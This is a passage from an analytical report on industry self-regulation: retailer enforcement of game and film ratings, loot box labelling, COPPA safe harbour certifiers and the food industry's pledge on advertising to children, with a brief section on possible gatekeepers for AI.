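| M-rated games | 20% | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 35% | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated DVDs | about half | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Music with a parental advisory label | about half | 72% | 64% | 47% |

Some chains were strict about games but lax about R-rated DVDs, so generally careful management cannot explain the gap. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, but only 49% of those who tried to buy an R-rated DVD. In 2008 Best Buy refused 80% of teenagers who tried to buy M-rated games and 38% of those who tried to buy R-rated DVDs.

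Music's poor record may be partly due to its parental advisory label, which warns of explicit content but doesn't give cashiers an age to check, as a video game's M rating does. This can't explain the poor record of DVDs, because the R rating also sets the limit at 17.

Specialist shops did not all restrict sales strictly, though each might be expected to protect the reputation of the industry it depended on. GameStop, the specialist games chain, refused 94% of the teenagers in 2008, more than any other game seller in the survey. But Trans World, which specialised in music and films, sold labelled CDs to 77% of them and R-rated DVDs to 78%.

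A better explanation may be that some industries took their own ratings more seriously than others. In 2009 the FTC told Congress that the film and games industries had made progress in not marketing adult products to children, while the music industry had not significantly changed its practices since 2000, according to eSchool News' *FTC violent content still marketed to kids* (2009). Games companies also had more reason to fear legislation, since several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors, though courts struck them down.

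The fall from 84% to 13% is much larger than any improvement in the chemical industry's record, and the FTC measured it without relying on the shops' own reports. But there was no comparison group, and the surveys themselves may have caused some of the improvement, because the FTC published results for each chain and no retailer wants to be known for selling violent games to 13-year-olds. The later surveys also covered only chains, and they could not measure how many children got the games from parents, friends or the internet.

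### Loot boxes on the label

When games are sold as downloads, no cashier checks the buyer's age. Downloads also made it easier to sell things inside games, including loot boxes, which contain random rewards that players see only after paying. Because this resembles gambling, ESRB and PEGI announced in April 2020 that they would label games containing loot boxes. Leon Xiao, a researcher in games law, tested the labels in two studies.

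Xiao compared PEGI's and ESRB's decisions on boxed games. Of 66 games both had rated, they agreed on 26 (39%). Most of the disagreements arose because PEGI had invited publishers to add the loot box label to older games and ESRB had not. After Xiao removed those games and a few other excusable cases, the bodies agreed on 26 of the remaining 31 (84%). This method cannot detect a loot box that both bodies missed.

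One of the failures involved *Genshin Impact*, a very popular game that makes its money largely from random draws for new characters. It went without the American label for more than two years because its publisher had not declared the draws and ESRB's raters had not noticed them. ESRB admitted the mistake and corrected it. It told Xiao that its checks after release concentrated on content that could change the age rating, and that loot boxes did not affect the rating.

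For phone games, nobody reviews the content before release. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), to which both bodies belong, generates a rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Xiao randomly sampled 100 games on Google's Play Store that earlier research had found to contain loot boxes. Only 29 carried the label. He played the other 71 and found loot boxes in all of them.

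IARC, whose chairman was also ESRB's president, replied that the label applied only to games submitted for rating from February 2022, and admitted it had no excuse for three games that lacked it. Xiao answered that all 29 labelled games also predated February 2022, and that he had easily found 11 unlabelled games released since. IARC said developers had submitted many of those 11 before the cut-off, which nobody outside can check. It also agreed to label 79 of the 84 games he had reported by then, but it labelled only the versions he had pointed out. A few days later, the English version of *Castle Clash* had the label, but the other 14 versions on the Play Store, with over 35 million downloads between them, did not.

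PEGI told Xiao that only 2–3% of the console and computer games it rates contain loot boxes. Around four-fifths of the highest-earning phone games do. Yet the industry checked phone games less closely than console and computer games.

### Britain's loot box principles

In 2022 the British government decided to let the games industry try regulating loot boxes itself before considering a law. Ukie, the British games trade body, published 11 principles in July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-earning iPhone games. They drew one sample in January 2024 and another on 18 July, when the year ended. They spent an hour in each game looking for loot boxes and found them in 83 games in the first sample and 81 in the second.

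| Games with loot boxes that | January 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| asked for a parent's consent before an under-18 bought one | 0% | 0% |
| disclosed loot boxes on their App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| gave the odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| gave the odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

Some games shut out anyone who admitted to being under 18, but a child could usually get in by giving a different age. The zeros depend on counting these games as non-compliant. Counting all of them as compliant would raise the July figure to 12.5%.

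In June 2024 Xiao sent Ukie and the government a list of the 81 games that had broken either of the two disclosure rules, with screenshots. Both rules already applied before the 18 July deadline, one through advertising regulation and the other through Apple's terms. All 81 games were still in the App Store after the deadline. Three no longer showed any loot boxes, and none of the others fully complied.

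The sample consisted of the highest earners, so obscure developers do not explain these results. Electronic Arts, Activision Blizzard King, Take-Two and Hutch Games all sat on the working group that designed the principles, and Xiao and Lund found that each company broke at least one. Xiao and Lund expected smaller games to do worse but did not test them. In the July sample, 19 of the 68 games that researchers had previously examined disclosed their loot boxes, compared with none of the 13 that were new to research. Thirteen games is a small sample, but the gap is consistent with what happened after individual complaints. Hutch, for example, added its disclosure only after Xiao complained to the advertising regulator.

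When Ukie launched the principles, it said that companies could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores. It responded to the study by saying that it was not a regulator and had no formal enforcement powers, according to mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*. It also objected that the researchers had used a narrow sample from a single platform, ignored the parental controls built into phones, and not had their work peer reviewed.

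The last objection is wrong, because Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025) reviewed the finished study, and reviewers had approved its plan in March 2024. The complaint about parental controls is more serious. A parent can set an iPhone to ask permission for every purchase. Xiao and Lund chose not to count this because, they argued, the parent usually sees only a request to buy the game's own currency, with no sign that the child will spend it on loot boxes. Even if they were wrong, phone settings would not explain why so few games disclosed their loot boxes or the odds.

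Legal rules have had mixed results too. Chinese law requires games to publish the odds for loot boxes, and an earlier study found that 95.6% of high-earning games with loot boxes there did so. In Britain, where the requirement was Apple's, the figure was 64% in 2021. Belgium applied its gambling law to ban loot boxes, but in 2022, 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games there still sold them.

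From June 2026 PEGI automatically gives newly submitted games with loot boxes a rating of 16, according to Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update*, so the boxes now affect the age rating as well as the label. On 4 December 2026 the government told the industry to strengthen its protections, in DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026). In a government-commissioned survey of more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children, 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Presses Game Industry to Tighten Loot-Box Safeguards for Children* (2026). Tupikova (2026), in *UK Loot Box Plan*, writes that the industry must produce a four-point plan by late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress lags, much as it threatened to do in 2022.

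### What makes a gatekeeper effective

A gatekeeper has little power if its customers can easily go elsewhere. The comics wholesalers lost their power over publishers once publishers could sell through specialist shops. Apple's position was stronger than the wholesalers' had ever been, because British iPhone owners could get games only from its store, but it removed none of the games on Xiao's list.

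Checking also has to be easy. A wholesaler only had to look for a seal, and a cashier for a letter on the box, because reviewers had already done the harder work. Finding every loot box in a game can take many hours of play. But the difficulty of checking does not explain why the games on Xiao's list stayed on sale, because he had already checked them.

Apple's incentives probably matter more. A gatekeeper needs something to lose if it lets a bad product through. Wholesalers in the 1950s faced angry parents and new state laws, and American chains knew that the FTC might publish their names. Apple takes a share of what players spend on loot boxes, so it would lose money by removing a top-earning game, and it has faced few consequences for leaving such games on sale. Britain's advertising regulator aimed an enforcement notice about loot boxes at publishers and only informed Apple and Google,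 according to PocketGamer.biz's *UK's ASA issues enforcement notice on loot box transparency in ads*.

### Who could be a gatekeeper for AI

Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that train and run AI models, are the closest match to the comics wholesalers. A few companies dominate the business, and a developer without its own data centres needs one of them. However, the biggest developers increasingly have their own data centres, and the leading cloud companies also build AI models or invest in firms that do. A cloud provider that cut off a careless developer would lose a large customer and might be accused of suppressing a competitor.

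There are even fewer app stores, and they have removed some apps that make fake nudes. But most AI services also work in a web browser, so removal from an app store does less damage to a chatbot than to an iPhone game.

Model hosts, the websites where people download open-weight models, matter most for developers that no cloud contract or app store would restrain. In June 2022 Hugging Face, the best-known host, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. Hugging Face could do this whether or not Kilcher had signed a voluntary commitment. But people had already downloaded copies, and a developer refused by one host can publish the model elsewhere.

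None of these businesses can check a model as easily as a wholesaler could check a comic book's cover for a seal. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes specialists, and a host that receives thousands of models cannot do it for each one. The host could require a certificate from an outside tester, much as the wholesalers relied on Murphy's office. The tester would then decide which models reach the public, and one as strict as Murphy could keep out harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

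## Children's privacy certificates in the United States

Websites and apps for children can already buy a certificate from an outside reviewer, and American law rewards them for having one. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 bars commercial websites and online services from collecting personal information from a child under 13 without first notifying a parent and getting the parent's verifiable consent (Rijo, *Explaining COPPA*, 2026). The FTC writes the detailed rules. Personal information includes contact details, recordings and precise location. Since 2013 it has also included persistent identifiers, such as a phone's serial number, if a company could use them to recognise a child across different services. Without parental consent, an app may use these identifiers to run its own service and to show advertisements that match its content, but not to profile the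 child for targeted advertising.

COPPA binds firms whether or not they have a certificate, whereas comics publishers had no legal duty to follow the 1948 code. The voluntary part is the safe harbour programme, an FTC-approved private certification scheme whose members get gentler treatment under the Act.

### Who certifies, who pays and what members gain

The FTC approved programmes run by CARU, ESRB and the company TRUSTe in 2001, and one run by PRIVO in 2004, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Aristotle, kidSAFE and iKeepSafe followed, bringing the total to seven by 2018.

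Companies that want certificates pay for them. In 2017, the law firm King & Spalding described TRUSTe as a for-profit organisation that charged companies a yearly fee. ESRB sells annual memberships too.

The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, requires a programme to protect children about as well as the law does, or better. The programme must also review every member's privacy practices at least once a year and discipline members that fall short. It can discipline them by publishing the action it took, compensating consumers, arranging payments to the Treasury, referring repeat offenders to the FTC, or taking an equally effective step. Any one of these is enough, so a programme can meet the standard without ever referring a member to the FTC.

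In return, a member that follows its programme's guidelines counts as complying with COPPA. If it breaks them, the FTC considers the member's record in the programme before opening an investigation. When the FTC approved iKeepSafe, it said that members would in most circumstances face the programme's own discipline instead of a formal investigation. CARU's sales page, BBB National Programs' *CARU Safe Harbor Program and Requirements*, describes compliant members as "essentially insulated from FTC enforcement action".

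That protection is worth most to a firm with reason to fear an investigation, so the programmes seem likely to suffer from adverse selection unless the annual review catches such firms.

### Automated tests of 5,855 apps

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested how children's apps behaved. They took 5,855 of the most popular free apps in Designed for Families, a part of Google's Play Store that developers can enter if they agree to follow COPPA. A program tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes, on a phone with a modified version of Android that logged every time the app read protected data such as location. Another tool inspected what the phone sent over the internet. Random taps cannot amount to verifiable parental consent, so any data that left the phone was sent without that consent.

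About 57% of the apps were potentially breaking COPPA. The most common problem was sending sensitive data without standard encryption. Many apps also sent identifiers to companies whose terms forbid using their software in children's apps. Fewer apps sent location or contact details, but 81 of the 82 tested apps from one developer, Tiny Lab, shared GPS coordinates with advertisers. Those 81 made up over two-fifths of all the apps that sent GPS data.

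The researchers then looked for apps with a safe harbour certificate. Only CARU and kidSAFE listed whom they had certified, so for the other five programmes the researchers searched the web for seals, privacy policies and verification pages. They found 237 certified apps in all.

| Share of apps that | Certified (237) | Full sample (5,855) |
|---|---|---|
| sent location or contact data without consent | 10.1% | 4.8% |
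| sent GPS coordinates | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| sent an email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| sent the name or address of the Wi-Fi router | 6.3% | about 3% |
| sent identifiers to companies that ban children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |
| sent sensitive data unencrypted | 32.5% | 40.0% |

The first row combines the next three with phone numbers, which no certified app sent. Most of the gap between certified apps and the rest comes from Wi-Fi data, which can reveal a child's location even if the app never asks for location permission. Certified apps were no better or worse than the rest on GPS and email, and somewhat better on encryption. Of the certified apps, 65.8% sent persistent identifiers. This can be lawful, depending on how the recipient uses them, which can't be determined by testing the app.

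The share of certified apps that sent location or contact data varied widely by certifier. TRUSTe had certified only 24 apps in the sample, and ten of them sent such data. The figures were seven of 57 for PRIVO, four of 42 for kidSAFE and one of four for iKeepSafe. CARU and ESRB had one each, out of 109 apps between them, which is under 2% and well below the rate in the full sample. Without TRUSTe, the rate for certified apps falls from 10.1% to 6.6%. The doubling therefore reflects one certifier more than certificates in general, but even that comparison is shaky because TRUSTe's 24 apps came from just seven companies.

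The one app counted as a CARU failure was *Rail Rush*, which sent location data to advertising companies, some of it unencrypted. Its maker, the games company Miniclip, was probably not a CARU member by then, since CARU had ended the company's membership in 2015. Reyes and colleagues relied on a web page listing CARU's supporters, and that list may have included firms outside the certification programme.

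Some limits apply to the whole study. Reyes and colleagues described potential violations, not proven ones, because an automated test cannot judge whether COPPA's exemptions apply. In a trial on 401 apps, the random tapping failed to trigger 34% of the data flows, against 20% for a human tester, and it rarely got past a login screen. The sample includes only the certified apps that the researchers could find, though they thought few others existed because TRUSTe's chief executive had disclosed that the company had certified only 20 firms for COPPA. They also did not adjust for developer size or the amount of advertising in an app, and certificates may appeal to commercial developers whose apps contain more advertising software.

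All the apps in the full sample had promised Google that they would follow COPPA. The study therefore compares apps that had a paid certificate with apps that mostly had only the free promise, and it cannot show how either group compares with developers that promised nothing. As the gatekeeper, Google had the means to check whether apps kept the promise, but Reyes and colleagues found little or no sign that it enforced it. Google also owned Crashlytics, one of the banned tools that children's apps were using.

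Reyes and colleagues suspected that many violations were accidental. Facebook's advertising software, for example, let developers mark an app as a children's app, but 92% of the apps that used the software either left the setting blank or set it to false. One developer set it correctly in one princess game and wrongly in another. A certifier could catch such a mistake by running the app, but not by reading only the privacy policy. The researchers could test about 1,000 apps a day on eight phones.

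### Website seals and the trouble with lax checks

TRUSTe had already done poorly in an earlier, larger comparison. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed general privacy seals, which are separate from COPPA certificates. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software registered at each site with a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed any downloads on a test computer to check for spyware.

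Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 were untrustworthy by this measure, or 5.4%. Among sites without it, the share was 2.5%. Edelman explains what this means for a visitor with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For a seal to be evidence that a site is trustworthy, trustworthy sites must be more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

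Lax checking can produce this result even if the certifier is honest. A well-known, honest site gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious one may keep customers who would otherwise have left. Careful checking would force the dubious site to reform or be refused, but if the certifier mostly takes applicants at their word, the site only has to pay the fee, which at TRUSTe was at most $7,999 a year. The certifier also loses income whenever it refuses an applicant. Visitors ought to learn eventually that the seal is worthless, but if they learn slowly, bad sites can benefit from the reputation of the good ones that joined first.

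TRUSTe's history fits this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. But Edelman had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged past members by their later conduct.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. With so few cases, the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate went against BBBOnLine, though this result was not significant either. The evidence against TRUSTe is therefore stronger than the evidence for BBBOnLine. Strictness also limited BBBOnLine's size. It reported issuing only 631 certificates in total, built up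 a backlog, and eventually closed the scheme to new applicants.

Responding to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said its process was rigorous: 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate, and every site that earned one had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated harmless sites as untrustworthy. This objection has some force, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit junk mail or spyware at the time, so a site could follow them all and still fail Edelman's test. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

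TRUSTe was less convincing about the four sites Edelman had named. Two had since left the programme, and a TRUSTe employee wrote below the post that companies had left because Edelman pointed them out. A third had appeared on the member list through a database error. The fourth was still certified and would have to submit its tracking software to a new scheme. Removing the one mistaken entry lowers Edelman's figure only from 5.4% to 5.3%.

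### Action against certifiers and members

In November 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public it performed them. In April 2017 it paid New York State $100,000 over its children's programme, because it had not properly checked certified websites for other companies' trackers. TRUSTe kept its status as a certifier, and the FTC approved changes to its programme that July.

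In early 2021, FTC staff told Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members adequately, and the company withdrew. In August 2021 the FTC announced that it had removed Aristotle's programme from its approved list, the first such removal in the scheme's two decades. Members could no longer rely on Aristotle's certificate for protection under COPPA. The programme may have been small, since Reyes and colleagues had found only one free Android app with its certificate.

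Miniclip, the maker of *Rail Rush*, joined CARU's programme in 2009 and went on claiming to belong for about four years after CARU ended its membership, according to the FTC. In advice to other businesses, the FTC noted that Miniclip had said on its website that CARU had certified it as compliant with COPPA. The settlement barred Miniclip from making such claims again but included no fine. If Reyes and colleagues' test was right, one of its games was sending children's locations to advertisers during those years.

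Expulsion was supposed to leave Miniclip open to action by the FTC, but for years none followed. After the settlement, an FTC commissioner called for an overhaul of the programmes, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported. The campaign group Public Knowledge (2024) explained that the commissioner was concerned partly because the FTC has five years to seek civil penalties, so an expelled firm may escape them if nobody investigates it promptly.

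CARU has also faced complaints that it was too lenient with firms it kept in its program. The watchdog Truth in Advertising (2023) protested when CARU declined to audit a Walmart game on Roblox again. CARU had already decided that the game complied with COPPA and with its own guidelines.

Until 2025, outsiders had little chance of checking any of this. Programmes did not have to publish their members or, as Public Knowledge pointed out, name violators in their annual reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) required each programme to post, by 21 July 2025, a list of its members and of every website or service it had certified, and to update the list every six months. A parent or a rival can now check a claim like Miniclip's in a few minutes.

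The FTC receives more information than the public does. Each programme's annual report to the FTC must now name members that have left and include copies of consumers' complaints about violations. From 2028, programmes must also explain to the FTC every three years what technology they use to assess members, which could reveal whether they test apps or mainly read policies. The public lists cover only current members, so a firm disappears from them whether it was expelled or left by choice.

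*Foghorn Whistle Blows*, by CARU's parent organisation, BBB National Programs, welcomed the changes and noted that CARU had long reviewed members' data security as well as their privacy policies. PRIVO argues that people should judge a programme by how many problems it gets members to fix. This is fair, because a violation that a certifier catches before release would never appear in a test like the one by Reyes and colleagues, and such fixes also count towards the programmes' added effect. But the programmes give the FTC only summaries of their review results, so outsiders cannot compare the problems they fixed with the ones they missed.

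### Who paid the largest penalties

If certified firms were safer, few of the firms that paid large sums under COPPA should have had certificates. But for most of the big cases, public records do not establish whether the firm had one.

| Company | Year | Settlement | Certified at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok and ByteDance | 2026 | $400 million | Not established |
| Epic Games (*Fortnite*) | 2022 | $275 million | Not established |
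| Google and YouTube | 2019 | $170 million | Not established |
| Amazon (Alexa) | 2023 | $25 million | Not established |
| Microsoft (Xbox) | 2023 | $20 million | Not established |
| Cognosphere (*Genshin Impact*) | 2025 | $20 million | Not established |
| Disney (YouTube videos) | 2025 | $10 million | Not established |
| Musical.ly | 2019 | $5.7 million | No |

These are settlements, not court findings. TikTok is to pay $300 million immediately and the rest when a court cancels the earlier order against Musical.ly, its predecessor. The Justice Department (2026) stressed that nobody had determined liability. Epic's figure excludes another $245 million that it paid over unwanted purchases in its games.

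Most of these cases predate the public member lists. Even a list can leave the answer unclear, because a certificate usually covers a particular product. The kidSAFE Seal Program's *Official Membership Page* lists a parental-consent tool made by a subsidiary of Epic, but this doesn't show whether *Fortnite* was certified in 2022. ESRB's *Kids Seal Certified Products* (2025) lists several games with Disney characters, but other companies can make such games under licence. The Justice Department says the order against Disney concerned its videos on YouTube.

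Disney did have an earlier connection with a programme through its subsidiary Marvel. Marvel's site Marvelkids.com carried CARU's seal when the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, filed a complaint accusing the site of breaking COPPA. The site then seems to have left the programme, as Next TV's *CARU* reported.

A list of penalties will also tend to miss members that break the rules, because membership offers gentler treatment. In 2016 New York's attorney general settled with four companies over trackers on their children's websites. Viacom, Mattel and JumpStart paid a total of $835,000, while Hasbro paid nothing because it belonged to a safe harbour programme.

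So there were violators both inside and outside the programmes. The app tests give the best indication of the proportions. Certified apps were about twice as likely as the full sample to send location or contact data without consent, but only 24 certified apps did so, compared with about 280 apps in the full sample. More than nine in ten offenders had no certificate that the researchers could find. Certification did not reliably identify careful developers, and so few firms were certified that even perfect checks would not have changed much.

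The new lists suggest that this is still true of the largest services. In May 2026 BBB National Programs listed 13 members of CARU's programme, including Pokémon, Hershey, the petition site Change.org and the music retailer Guitar Center. ESRB's list is mostly games and toy brands, and neither list includes TikTok or YouTube.

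## Food companies' promises on advertising to children

Members of the American food industry's pledge on advertising to children have kept their promises almost perfectly, with little of the rule-breaking seen with the privacy certificates. Researchers and the industry disagree about how much healthier this has made the advertising children see.

In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, warned that advertising for unhealthy food put children's health at risk. That November, the Council of Better Business Bureaus and ten large companies launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI). BBB National Programs, which also runs CARU, now runs the initiative. Its *Children's Food & Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI)* lists the founding companies as Campbell Soup, Coca-Cola, General Mills, Hershey, Kellogg, Kraft, Mars, McDonald's, PepsiCo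 and Unilever. By 2024 the initiative had 21 members.

Each member promised either to stop advertising to children under 12 or to advertise to them only products that met nutritional limits. At first, each company set its own limits. Kellogg's were 200 calories, 2 grams of saturated fat, 230 milligrams of sodium and 12 grams of added sugar per serving. An outsider can check numbers like these, unlike the vague wording of some later AI commitments. Companies also had some freedom to decide which programmes counted as aimed at children. Until 2010, some counted a programme only if children made up at least half its audience.

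### Who joined

Most of the biggest advertisers joined. The FTC calculated in *A Review of Food Marketing to Children and Adolescents* (2012) that members accounted for 82% of spending on marketing food to children in 2006 and 89% in 2009. These percentages probably leave out smaller firms, because the FTC ordered only large food marketers to report their spending, 44 for 2006 and 48 for 2009. The spending also includes the toys that restaurants give away with children's meals, which cost $341 million in 2009.

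Members' share looks smaller in a count of commercials. Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, found that members aired 70% of the food commercials in children's programmes on seven channels in 2013. Most of the rest came from two non-members, the pizza chain Chuck E. Cheese (14.7% of all food commercials) and the sweets maker Topps (9.0%), according to Medical Xpress' *Food industry achieved only baby steps to improve nutritional quality of foods* (2015). Members' share has since fallen steeply in the initiative's own annual count. Range and Fentonmiller (2025), in *A Report on Compliance and Progress During 2024*, attribute the fall mainly to members giving up advertising to children.

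| Year | Measure | Members' share |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Spending on marketing food to children | 82% |
| 2009 | Spending on marketing food to children | 89% |
| 2013 | Food commercials in children's programmes, seven channels | 70% |
| 2022 | Food commercials on children's networks | 71% |
| 2023 | Food commercials on children's networks | 57% |
| 2024 | Food commercials on children's networks | 30% |

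The proportion of members advertising food to children fell from more than three-quarters in 2011 to less than a quarter in 2024. A member that stops advertising drops out of the count, so the members' share would fall to zero if they all pledged to stop and kept the pledge. The fall to 30% therefore does not mean that the pledge lost most of its reach. The members' share of the total hazard is probably still much more than 30%.

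Kellogg split in two in late 2023, and the program did lose its American cereal business, WK Kellogg, which was not a member in 2024. Including WK Kellogg's brands would raise the members' share that year to 40%. BBB National Programs nevertheless states on its website that members account for most of the food advertising on children's television.

Some members gave up very little by joining. In 2009, soft-drink companies aimed about 97% of their youth marketing at teenagers, whom the pledge did not cover, so Coca-Cola probably lost little by promising not to advertise to younger children at all.

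### What the compliance rate counts

Range and Fentonmiller, who work for the initiative, put members' compliance on television in 2024 at 99.4%. A commercial complies if the food meets the nutrition criteria, or if children under 13 make up less than 30% of the programme's audience. The rate covers all the members' television commercials, including the many in programmes that few children watch. A company that ran 990 commercials for sweets during the evening news and ten during cartoons would score 99% despite breaking its promise every time it advertised to children.

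The initiative measures compliance strictly in another respect. Members buy most television time long in advance and promise only to avoid programmes that they expect to have many child viewers. If the audience turns out younger than expected, the commercial lowers the compliance rate even though it usually breaks no promise.

Independent researchers agree that members keep their promises. Kunkel and colleagues found that every member had kept to its own nutritional limits. The initiative's staff checked more than 1,000 websites, apps, games and YouTube channels in 2024. Only one case needed action by a member, after an error by the game platform Roblox briefly showed children an advertisement for Sour Patch Kids sweets. The initiative can expel a member for repeated breaches or refer it to a regulator, but it has little reason to because members rarely break their promises.

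### The same kinds of food, before and after

Kunkel and colleagues studied whether the promises had changed the food in the commercials. In early 2007, before the pledges took effect, and again in early 2013, they recorded one episode of every regular children's programme on the seven channels. They found 625 food commercials in the first sample and 354 in the second. They graded the products with a federal health department system. It classes foods such as vegetables as "go" foods, suitable for every day, foods such as waffles as "slow" foods, for a few times a week, and foods such as cookies and fried chicken as "whoa" foods, only for occasional treats.

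Whoa foods accounted for 79.4% of the commercials in 2007 and 80.5% in 2013. WGBH's *Promises, Promises* (2015) reported a 2013 figure of 75% for members alone. Since members aired 70% of the commercials, about 93% of non-members' commercials must have been for whoa foods. We would expect this gap if careful firms join and risky ones stay out. The pledge probably did not create it, because members' commercials had not improved significantly since 2007.

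Food commercials did become less frequent, falling from 8.5 an hour in the 2007 sample (73.5 hours of television) to 6.4 an hour in the 2013 sample (55 hours). A child who watched the same amount of television in both years would have seen about a quarter fewer, but the mix was no healthier.

Elaine Kolish, then the initiative's director, called the grading system flawed and said that progress had been substantial. Before the pledge, some cereals contained 15 grams of sugar per serving, and by 2015 members could advertise to children only those with 10 grams or less. Her objection has some merit, because a cereal can lose a third of its sugar and still be graded a "whoa" food. Kunkel replied that the companies had defined healthy food to suit their own interests.

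The FTC had found some evidence for Kolish's side. The pledge covered television commercials but not packaging or shop displays. Between 2006 and 2009, the foods that members advertised on television improved more than those they promoted on packages and in shops, with larger cuts in calories, sugar and sodium. A general trend towards healthier food should have affected both. However, members could have caused some of the difference by moving their less healthy products off television and into shop displays, which would do less for children's diets.

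### Who decides what is "healthier"

The same disagreement appears in other countries. In a 2013 systematic review, Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein found that industry-sponsored reports showed very high adherence to voluntary codes, while peer-reviewed papers showed that children still saw a lot of advertising for unhealthy food. Both findings can be right. Aprifel's *Junk food advertising to children* explains that the peer-reviewed papers used one set of definitions while each company used its own. One cereal company was willing to advertise products with up to 35 grams of sugar per 100 grams, but the papers classed anything above 20 grams as unhealthy.

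In April 2011, four US federal agencies proposed a common standard, also voluntary. After extensive industry lobbying, Congress told the FTC to study the costs and benefits first, and the standard stalled, according to Powell (2013). The initiative's members agreed on their own uniform criteria in 2011 and had to meet them by the end of 2013, too late to affect Kunkel's second sample.

The new criteria did require changes. The FTC calculated that 64% of members' television advertising to children in 2009 was for products that would need less sugar, sodium or saturated fat, or fewer calories, to qualify. The pledge has become stricter since companies signed it. Members have tightened several limits, and it now covers children up to 12 and programmes where they make up at least 30% of the audience.

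Stricter criteria probably improved what members advertised. Powell, Leider and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Children’s Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, applied the federal agencies' abandoned standard to the food and drink commercials that children aged 6 to 11 saw during children's programmes. The share of members' commercials that were for products too high in sugar, sodium or fat fell from 95% in 2013 to 51% in 2022. Among non-members, it fell only from 90% to 79%. These figures exclude restaurants, which may be why non-members looked slightly better than members in 2013 but much worse in Kunkel's data.

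Even so, half of the members' commercials failed a standard that was itself lenient about sugar. Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023), in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children*, found that the typical cereal on the initiative's list of approved products was about 31% sugar in both 2017 and 2020. A 38-gram serving contains just under 12 grams of sugar, which is within the initiative's present limit of 12 grams of added sugar and the federal draft's limit of 13. (The 10-gram limit that Kolish mentioned dates from before a change in federal serving sizes.) The World Health Organization's European office would allow only 12.5 grams per 100 grams in a cereal advertised to children, and Chilean law allows 10.

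Members also tended to advertise the less healthy products on the list. Of 245 approved products, they advertised 86 on children's channels in 2021. Yogurts made up 53% of the approved foods but only 2% of the members' food commercials that children saw, whereas cereals made up 13% of the approved foods and 62% of the commercials. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is healthier, the median approved food scored 68, but the median across the commercials was 46. British rules forbid advertising a food to children if it scores 62 or less, so a company could keep its American promise while advertising products that it could not legally advertise to children in Britain.

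The definition of a children's programme matters even more. The 30% rule covers a cartoon with half a million viewers, 300,000 of them children, but not a talent show with ten million viewers, two million of them children. The Rudd Center (2013), a food policy research group, found that five of the ten programmes where children saw the most food advertising fell below the 30% line. Powell and colleagues found that by 2022 only 5% of the food commercials that 6- to 11-year-olds saw were in children's programmes, defined as those with an audience of at least 35% children. Lowering the line to 20% would have raised that share to only 18%.

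Range and Fentonmiller answer that the initiative was never meant to cover prime-time shows and sports, where most viewers are adults. They describe the members' promise fairly, but that promise leaves out most of the food advertising that children see on television.

### Fewer commercials and fewer viewers

Range and Fentonmiller also point to how much less food advertising children now see on television. The figures from Powell and colleagues support them:

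| Food commercials seen per year, ages 6 to 11 | 2013 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's programmes, members | 1,293 | 27 | −97.9% |
| Children's programmes, outsiders | 452 | 25 | −94.5% |
| All programmes, members | 2,868 | 462 | −83.9% |
| All programmes, outsiders | 1,992 | 583 | −70.7% |

The pledge probably explains little of this fall. Children were watching far less traditional television, and non-members' commercials fell almost as much. If members' commercials in children's programmes had fallen only as fast as non-members' did, a child would have seen about 72 of them in 2022 instead of 27. On that estimate, the pledge accounts for roughly 45 of the drop of 1,266 in members' total commercials.

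Even 45 may be too many, because members may have been leaving television faster than outsiders for other reasons. In programmes with fewer children in the audience, which the pledge mostly did not cover, members' commercials fell by 72% and outsiders' by 64%. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any effect the pledge had on outsiders. SuperAwesome, a large publisher of digital content for children, accepts food advertising only for products that meet the initiative's criteria, whether or not the advertiser is a member. Google allows no food advertising on YouTube Kids.

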